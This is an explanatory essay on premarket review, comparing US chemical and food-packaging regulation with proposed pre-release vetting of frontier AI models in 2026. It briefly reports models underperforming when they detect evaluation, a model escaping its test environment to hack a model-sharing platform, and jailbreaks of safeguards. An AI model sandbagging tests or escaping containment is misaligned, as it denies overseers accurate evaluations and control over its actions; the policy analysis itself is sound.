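# Reviewing new chemicals and organisms before their hazards are known, as a precedent for AI models

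## What it means to regulate a product before its hazards are known

Premarket review requires a public authority to examine a product before its maker may sell it. Governments apply it to medicines, pesticides, food additives, new industrial chemicals and some genetically engineered organisms. Researchers and legislators have also proposed it for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

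An authority that reviews a new product before sale has to decide without evidence from its use. *Environmental Risk Assessment of Chemicals*, an issue paper from SETAC, a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, distinguishes retrospective assessments, which estimate the harm from an exposure that has already happened, from prospective ones, which predict the harm from an exposure that assessors can only estimate. Review before sale is prospective. Some harms appear only after years, among very large numbers of users, or when people use the product in a way its maker never planned. A regulator who waits for evidence of such harms gives up the chance to prevent them, but acting earlier means relying on prediction. Laws on new chemicals, engineered organisms and risky experiments have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Their record is relevant to AI models, whose abilities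 are also partly unknown at release.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the harm a thing can cause, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Exposure is how much of the thing reaches people or the environment, by what route and for how long. Risk is the chance and size of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes the same distinction in the four steps of its *Human Health Risk Assessment*. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, work out how the effect grows with the dose, estimate how much people take in, and then combine the results and describe the uncertainties.

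Toxicologists divide a person's exposure by a reference value for toxicity and call the result the hazard quotient, although it reflects exposure as well as hazard. One such reference value is the oral reference dose, according to a glossary from ITRC, a coalition of US state environmental regulators. This is a daily intake that should do no appreciable harm over a lifetime. The National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms* gives its uncertainty as spanning perhaps a factor of ten.

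Suppose that a chemical has a reference dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day, each containing 0.35 milligrams of the chemical, takes in 0.7 milligrams, or 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing that intake by the reference dose gives a hazard quotient of 0.1. A spill that raises the concentration a hundredfold raises the quotient to 10, though the chemical's hazard is unchanged. A quotient above 1 means that the intake exceeds the level toxicologists are prepared to call safe, but it does not predict illness.

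For a new chemical, the maker can estimate exposure from its production plans, but nobody has yet done the studies needed to determine the reference dose. If the reference dose could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 milligram per kilogram, the same drinking water gives a quotient anywhere from 10 to 0.01, so the regulator cannot tell a serious problem from a trivial one. The right reference dose also isn't the same for everybody. EPA gives methylmercury as an example of a chemical that is much more toxic early in life.

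### Notification and approval

Under an approval regime, the maker may not proceed until the authority gives permission. A notification regime requires the maker to tell the authority first, but the maker may then proceed unless the authority acts. The two regimes differ most when the authority does nothing. US food packaging rules show how large that difference is, because the same products have gone through both.

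A food-contact substance is an ingredient of packaging or food-handling equipment, such as a coating or an adhesive, that is not meant to have any technical effect in the food. Before the late 1990s, a company that wanted explicit clearance for one usually filed a petition with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waited for approval. The statute gave the agency 180 days. According to *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, an article on a packaging-law website, the FDA lacked the resources to meet that limit, and reviews took two to four years on average. These delays kept products off the market even when no one had found a reason for concern.

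Congress reversed the default in 1997, so a company can now sell its product if the agency misses the deadline to object. The new law made notification the main route in place of petitions, according to FDA's *Regulatory Background of the Food Contact Substance Notification Program*. The company still files before it sells. The agency then has 120 days, according to FDA's *About the FCS Review Program*, and if it raises no safety objection in that time, the company may legally market the substance.

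That is a poor result if the agency was silent only because it had nobody to read the file. To guard against this, the regulation in FindLaw's *Action on a premarket notification for a food contact substance (FCN)* lets the FDA object to a notification if, during any part of the 120 days, the program lacked the funding that the statute requires.

Regulators can lack data as well as staff. Keller and Heckman's *Brief tutorial US food contact notification system*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the FDA can respond to missing data with a "deficiency letter" that declares the filing incomplete, which in effect extends the review. Notification can therefore work much like approval for a badly documented product, although reviewers can only ask for data they know they need.

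Names such as "notice" and "approval" are therefore a weak guide to how strict a regime is. US law on new industrial chemicals starts with a premanufacture notice (PMN), which a company files with EPA. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill before Congress in December 2026 that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced AI model. In both cases, the practical questions are what happens when the review deadline passes and what the authority can do if the file contains no hazard data.

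### The burden of proof and the two errors

A burden of proof determines who has to produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. Under a notification system, these can be different parties. A company that notifies the FDA of a new packaging material has to supply information supporting the material's safety, but if the agency fails to notice a gap in that information, the public bears the consequences.

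Most products can be sold without prior proof that they are safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary of its policy, European consumers must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which the law treats as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Authorities acting under the precautionary principle may also require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case, never for all products. This restriction makes sense because no finite set of studies can prove that a product is harmless in every use, so a general duty to prove it would keep almost every product off the market.

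Wherever the burden lies, the authority can err by admitting a harmful product or by blocking a harmless one. Admitting a harmful product leads to injuries, which are sometimes irreversible and often happen to people who never chose to use it. Blocking a harmless one prevents the good it would have done and discourages companies from developing other products that they expect to be treated the same way. Injured people can in principle be found and counted, but most people who would have gained from a product that never reached them do not know it, so an agency hears less about its excessive caution than about the harmful products it admitted.

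Suppose that admitting a harmful product causes a loss H, and that blocking a harmless one loses a benefit B. Admission has the better expected result only if the probability of harm is below B/(B + H). If B is 5 and H is 20, in any common unit, the authority should admit the product at any probability of harm under 20 percent. If H is 1,000, the limit drops to about half a percent. When hazards are unknown, the authority is unsure of both the probability and H, and their plausible values can easily support either decision.

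That makes information valuable in itself. The calculation leaves out the option of delaying or limiting the product while somebody studies it, which gives up part of B but may narrow the range enough to decide. For AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the chief task of regulation for now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

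### How developers build AI models, and why they may not know what a model can do

A general-purpose AI model is one that learns from broad data and that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. It consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

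In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to make the model do something harmful. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as search tools and filters that block dangerous requests, and release it. They may keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download.

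No one draws up a complete list of what the model can do at any stage. Training on a narrow task produces broad abilities, and developers discover many of them by trying the model. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic's new model was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, although the company had not explicitly trained it to be. The paper attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's previous model had almost never managed to develop a working attack by itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, looks for the same jump in about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and describes the model as a major advance in developing exploits. However, Anthropic found the skill before general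 release and at first offered the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The case is therefore strong evidence that models can gain abilities their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that developers' tests will miss those abilities.

Tests can also misstate what a model can do. A low score shows that a model failed with particular prompts, tools and computing time. Better elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out what a model can do, may produce a higher score. Some benchmarks reward shortcuts and so overstate ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed in experiments when under evaluation. Examining a model's internals does not resolve these uncertainties, because researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output.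 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the evaluation organisation METR, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The best-known argument for regulation based on this ignorance is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". According to the paper, a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but specific abilities can improve quite suddenly. Developers cannot test every possible task, and users find new abilities after release. For example, users discovered that a model solves more problems when a prompt asks it to reason step by step. Rules for particular uses, such as policing or infrastructure, would therefore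 miss dangers that nobody had foreseen. The problem is worse because safeguards can fail and models can spread through publication, imitation or theft. The paper, written partly by staff of AI companies, argues for risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, registration and reporting to regulators, and continued monitoring. It discusses licensing as a further option. It acknowledges that other researchers dispute the sudden jumps, and that its definition of a frontier model, roughly one among the most capable of its time, is too imprecise for a statute. It also warns against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

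### Five questions for comparing cases

The 2023 argument gives a reason to examine AI models before release, but it does not settle whether the methods that authorities use for chemicals and organisms would work on AI models. An analogy supports a policy only where the two cases share the features that made the policy work or fail, and five questions identify those features.

1. *Is the thing reviewed the same as the thing later used?* An effective food-contact notification covers only the substance that the company described in it, and a coating that passes review has the same chemical identity on the package. AI developers keep updating models after release, and their customers add tools or further training. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the abilities of an AI system come increasingly from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run it, as well as from the model.

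2. *Do known cases predict the new one?* Chemists often estimate the effects of an untested chemical from tested ones of similar structure, a method known as structure-activity reasoning. It is only as good as the assumption that similar structures behave alike. Earlier AI models play the corresponding part for later ones, and Anthropic's experience with hacking skills shows how badly a predecessor can mislead.

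3. *Does a cheap measure separate small risks from large?* Under the older food-packaging rules, the FDA could exempt a substance from the petition process if its concentration in the diet would not exceed 0.5 parts per billion. Legislators have looked to training computation for a similar dividing line in AI. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis of statutory definitions, identifies the weakness: computation stands in for ability, which in turn stands in for risk.

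4. *Can the thing be contained while it is studied?* A laboratory can hold a microbe behind physical barriers, and biologists at the Asilomar conference of 1975 relied on that when they planned how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. Limited release is the nearest equivalent for AI. On September 30, 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Such a barrier holds only while nobody steals the weights, and a thief can take them before any release.

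5. *Can the decision be changed when facts arrive?* This needs a legal power and a product that is still within reach. On the legal side, FDA (2024) widened the grounds on which the agency can declare a food-contact notification no longer effective, partly so that it could respond better to new safety information. But no order from a regulator removes a long-lived chemical from groundwater. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, whereas once it has published the weights it cannot recall the copies.

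## How AI models are reviewed before release in 2026

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The EU requires notice, three American states require publication, and the US federal government invites developers to offer early access. However, in June 2026 the US government used export law to force one of the most capable models off the market three days after its release. Members of Congress have since drafted three bills that would give the government explicit power to block a model.

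### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI by its use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the text, and in 2023 they rushed to modify it for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. They added separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model enters this class when its training computation passes a threshold or when the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it.

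Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice can fall due before training has finished. The notice must show that the model meets the condition, though the developer may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. Article 55 adds heavier duties, requiring the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does this work itself and hands over documentation if the Commission asks. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice also send it a safety report on each new model around the time of release.

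An AI developer can release its model the same day it notifies the Commission, whereas a maker of food packaging must wait for a review period to end. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to test a model itself, demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

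Legislators adopted those terms in 2024, and they may not all last. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. Stanciuc (2026) called the proposal "close to the architecture Brussels has just agreed to thin out" in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

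The American states rely on AI developers to publish information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, SB 53, came first, in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model above a computation threshold. Each must publish a framework that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. It must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new model, summarising its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from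 models they use only internally.

SB 53 is weaker than a notification regime. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, no official has to read it first, and the law gives no official the power to stop the release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including from a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives the framework some legal force, but how much depends on what the developer chose to promise in it.

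New York's law is much the same but allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An early federal draft largely adopted the state laws' definitions of which models, developers and risks are covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI backed four further bills in California, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots, and that the governor signed two of them in September.

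### The federal order of June 2, 2026

The federal government has chosen voluntary access. President Trump set out the terms in an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order applies to models based on their abilities, regardless of how much computation went into them. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Because the tests are secret, a developer has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

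Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". There is no minimum period. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public one. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

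The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that developers who take part keep control over when they release models to the public.

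That denial limits only what officials can base on one section of the order. Another section preserves the authority federal agencies already have by law. The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analysed the order for AI developers. Long before that deadline, ten days after the president signed the order, the government used one of its existing powers against a model already on sale.

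### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the company tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. According to the statement, none of the testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic expected people to find narrower tricks, and it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect and study them.

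On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive under export control law. The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to shut off both models for every customer.

Export law can apply to a model inside the country because it defines exports broadly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before the episode, explains that showing controlled software to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. It adds that the rules generally exempt software that its maker has published without restriction. The government could therefore use this power against a model that Anthropic ran on its own computers, but would have had much less control over a model whose weights anyone could download.

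The reasons for the directive remain unclear. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and it could say only that it believed it had seen the report behind the directive. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) adds that another company had discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing.

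Rep. Lieu's office later gave a different explanation when it announced a bill to require shutdown mechanisms. It said the two models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Which explanation is right matters for any future rule. If the problem was the models' skill, the government should have treated every equally skilled model the same way. A hole in the safeguards would instead have called for a standard for how large a hole justifies a recall. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak cannot justify one, because every developer's safeguards have such holes and applying that standard to all of them would halt almost all new releases.

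Fable returned after some weeks. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House, then released the model with new guardrails that limit its abilities and pass requests to weaker models more often. Sexton objects that the administration never explained why it lifted the restrictions or which changes had made the model safe. OpenAI also delayed its next model, GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

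In the United States, access is voluntary on paper, but the government has shown that it can remove one leading model and delay another. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Two interventions are thin evidence for that. They show that the government may intervene against a developer, which is a weaker constraint than requiring approval for every model.

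### Outside auditors by December 31

The White House has since added another voluntary arrangement, an accord with the leading developers. On December 3, 2026, the heads of its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

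The accord is nonbinding, so a company breaks no law if it misses the deadline or releases a model over its auditor's objection. Auditors could still find problems that the company's own staff missed or ignored. How much they find will depend on their access, and the public will learn more if auditors are allowed to publish their findings.

### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

The three bills in Congress would replace these informal arrangements with legal duties. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who examines a model and whether it needs approval before release.

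| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who examines the model | What the bill would mean for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the company | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
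| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs no approval, but the government may block a dangerous model |

Only MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, is plainly an approval regime. The SAFE AI Act combines compulsory testing with a veto. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. That would require developers to produce the evidence. Jacobs, a Democrat, describes the emergency power more narrowly, as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A regulator who doesn't yet know what a model can do might struggle to prove immediate danger, so the bill's effect would depend on how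 much the Secretary could do under the ordinary safety standards.

SAFE also covers models that a company uses only internally. Lieu's office recounts how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check at public release would come too late to prevent such an incident. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

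The FRONTIER Act would require the least. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision. The July version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would have required developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deployed it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would also have licensed private companies, known as independent verification organisations, to check the largest developers. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then have suspended or restricted the model, even during development.

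That version sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. The bill's text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A small harm to each of a million users would not qualify. Because the risk must be foreseeable, the definition also excludes some of the surprises that make people want models reviewed.

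*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) analyses a proposed framework that specifies what happens if an evaluator runs out of time, which the descriptions above do not. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block any, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. US food-packaging law also lets a product go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline. Under an approval regime such as MONITOR, a staff shortage would instead delay releases, which would give developers a reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator.

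### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Sexton argues that the government should be required to review every frontier model before public release, and that any model that fails should stay off the market. His memo compares AI with medicines, nuclear energy and cars. Cars are a poor comparison because American manufacturers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator intervenes afterwards, through recalls.

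A better argument in Sexton's memo is that mandatory vetting would attach rules to a veto the government already has, rather than create a new one. Export law lets the government stop a release without testing the model or giving reasons, while developers can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like. Sexton wants decisions to be transparent, time-limited and as reversible as possible, and he wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to receive new models first.

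The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. He leaves open whether CAISI or private verifiers should vet the models. CAISI could use classified information more easily but would be more exposed to political interference. Private verifiers might work faster, but the developers would be paying them.

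The usual objection is that review causes delay. Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months while the FDA can take years. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. More money and firm deadlines would address at least part of this objection.

A more serious difficulty is that perhaps nobody knows how to vet the models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." Its author favours private verifiers, presumably in the hope that they will develop better tests. But without good tests, a private verifier would be no better placed than an agency, and if the law required a verdict, either would issue one anyway.

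The Fable episode supports this doubt. The model had undergone thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the government, yet officials learned of the jailbreak only around the time of release. A mandatory review would quite possibly have cleared the model. Sexton partly anticipates this when he calls a finding of safety an assessment rather than a scientific fact and asks for oversight to continue after release. Judging by this case, a vetting law might do little to help officials foresee problems, and its clearer benefit would be a published rule for what happens when someone finds one.

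### Cato's objections to vetting

The Cato Institute sees the same episode as a warning against government control of releases. Its first complaint is that the control is arbitrary, because no one knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The lack of a public standard is hard to excuse, even if the administration were to answer that the relevant tests are classified and that publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers. Those reasons would only justify keeping a particular technique secret.

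Cato also says nothing had indicated that the government might use export controls this way. The legal memorandum on existing authorities weakens that claim, since it had listed export controls among the most promising tools and described new uses of them as likely in the near future. But a memorandum by legal researchers is not notice from the government, and Cato reports that the action surprised the industry.

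Arbitrariness is as much a reason to put vetting into law as to oppose it. Cato calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and undesirable for a technology that moves so fast. Yet it concedes that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and that a process created by Congress would give companies public reasons and a chance to appeal. It asks Congress for a statutory regime limited to significant risks. Anthropic, whose model the government shut down, asks for something similar, including a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Sexton, Cato and Anthropic therefore all want a statute, but they disagree about how much it should cover.

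Cato's second objection is capture, meaning that the regulated companies may come to steer the regulator. Cato gives no example from AI, but the current proposals offer some grounds for concern. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and OpenAI has given Congress a list of what it wants. Verifiers paid by developers also have a motive to please them. One reply is to let the government do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government-run assessment to be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

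Cato's third objection is that officials who can hold back a model can use that power to retaliate against a company they dislike. This objection is harder to answer when the government does the testing. Cato considers the danger greater for AI because AI products generate speech. Sexton supports vetting but shares the suspicion. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's falling-out with the Department of War, and whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment for a similar jailbreak.

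The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. The directive followed a technical report from another company, and the delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had cooperated by testing Fable's safeguards with the government and still lost its model, so its case is little evidence of what happens to companies that refuse.

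The best protection against retaliation would be a decision-maker the White House cannot easily instruct and written reasons that a court can review. Private verifiers would add some independence from the White House, but under the July version of FRONTIER the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, still made the final decision. The federal testing centre may be less independent than its place in the Commerce Department suggests. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

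## How the US reviews new chemicals before manufacture

Congress has already used both of the defaults it is now considering for AI models to regulate new industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company could make a new chemical if EPA did not act during the review period. Amendments in 2016 required the company to wait for EPA's decision. Neither version of the law requires the company to test the chemical for toxicity before filing for review.

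### One notice, from filing to inventory

A chemical is new under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) if it is not on the TSCA Inventory, a list of chemicals made in or imported into the United States that EPA first published in 1979. The law excludes products that other statutes cover, such as pesticides and food. It also excludes mixtures, so a company that blends listed chemicals in a new way does not have to file a premanufacture notice. Laboratories may make small amounts of a new chemical for research without filing one. *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the early reviews worked.

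Unless an exemption applies, anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice identifies the chemical and gives its intended uses, expected production, byproducts, disposal methods and the number of workers who will be exposed to it. The company must also submit any test results it already has on the chemical's effects on health or the environment.

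EPA's reviewers then check the chemical's identity, estimate how much of it will reach workers, consumers and the environment, and estimate what harm it could do. They also judge whether the company's market forecasts are plausible. In 1982 EPA added a meeting at about day 15 to drop chemicals of little concern from review. Most of the notices in the study predated this change and went to a meeting at day 45, after which about 7 percent of them went on to detailed review. Reviewers could telephone the company for missing data. If the company had none, they could assume a reasonable worst case or negotiate for new tests. EPA may extend the review to 180 days, and a company can ask to stop the clock while it gathers information.

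EPA often grants partial permission. One early notice described an ingredient for commercial cleaning products. EPA was satisfied that professional cleaners could use it safely but was worried about consumers. It let manufacture begin under a consent order, a binding agreement with the company, that required more toxicity data before the company made the ingredient for a new use.

Once the company reports that it has started production, EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory. Other companies can then make it without filing a notice, unless EPA has written a separate rule for new uses. Reviewers therefore have to judge forecasts of the chemical's uses and quantities, which may change, as well as the chemical itself. In the notices that the Office of Technology Assessment examined, companies expected production of about 30 chemicals to grow at least fiftyfold by the third year.

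### Notice without required tests

EPA's *Assessing Risk*, a web page from before the 2016 amendments, explains that the law sets no minimum data requirement and that fewer than half of notices include toxicity results. For the rest, EPA's scientists predict toxicity from structurally similar chemicals.

The Office of Technology Assessment measured this gap by examining 740 notices, which included all those EPA received up to June 1981 and another 70 from June 1982. Its staff recorded which of 45 kinds of information each notice contained. More than 90 percent gave the chemical's identity, uses and expected production, but 47 percent contained no toxicity data. Only 17 percent had a test relevant to cancer, birth defects or mutations, the three effects that TSCA singles out for concern.

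| Test result in the notice | All 740 notices | 366 non-polymers | 374 polymers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose when swallowed | 43% | 61% | 26% |
| Eye irritation | 37% | 52% | 23% |
| Mutations or other effects on DNA | 17% | 27% | 7% |
| Effects of repeated doses | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Toxicity to fish | 9% | 13% | 4% |

Polymers are long chains of repeating units, usually too large to enter cells, so companies had less reason to test them. Companies also submitted more toxicity data on chemicals meant for consumers. Both patterns suggest that they focused their testing roughly where harm was most likely. But they submitted no toxicity data for about 40 percent of the non-polymers they planned to make in quantities above 10,000 kilograms a year, including about 30 percent of the consumer chemicals in that group.

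The study counted test results but did not judge whether EPA needed the missing ones, so it cannot show how often the agency decided wrongly. Later figures do not suggest that notices improved. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, wrote before the 2016 amendments that 67 percent of notices contained no test data and 85 percent contained no health data. He may have counted differently, so the two sets of figures do not establish a trend.

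A law that requires companies to submit only the test results they already have saves them the cost of testing harmless chemicals. But it also gives them a reason not to test, because they would have to disclose any bad results.

### Evidence of risk as the price of evidence

To order tests under the 1976 law, EPA had to show that the available information was insufficient for a reasoned evaluation. It also had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that the company would make a great deal of it, with substantial release or human exposure. The lack of data on an untested chemical easily met the first requirement but made it hard to show a possible risk, a problem Denison calls a Catch-22.

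His example is a consent order for a carbon nanotube, a microscopic tube of carbon atoms, whose maker had submitted no test data. EPA said it could not determine the effects on human health and required a test, because other research had found that certain nanotubes act like asbestos. The agency had no comparable evidence of harm to wildlife, so although it had just as little data on the nanotube itself, it said it expected no significant environmental effects and required no environmental tests.

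EPA could avoid this problem if a chemical resembled a known poison or if the company planned to make it in large quantities. Formal EPA action kept nine of the chemicals in the 1983 study out of production. Six were phthalates, a group in which government scientists had recently found carcinogens, and two were benzidine dyes, a family long associated with cancer in humans. In each case EPA asked for tests and the company withdrew its notice. The law was therefore weakest for unfamiliar chemicals that companies planned to make in modest amounts, even though toxicologists were least able to predict the hazards of these chemicals.

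EPA also obtained warning labels, tests and other concessions informally. Altogether, it had acted on 66 notices, about 4.4 percent of those it had received. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to say whether that was too few, because that depends on how many new chemicals are dangerous.

### The findings required since 2016

The 2016 amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, ended permission by silence. Section 5 of the amended law bars a company from starting manufacture until EPA has made one of five findings:

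- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, in which case EPA must restrict or ban it.
- The information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation.
- In the absence of sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.
- The company will make the chemical in substantial quantities, with substantial release or human exposure.
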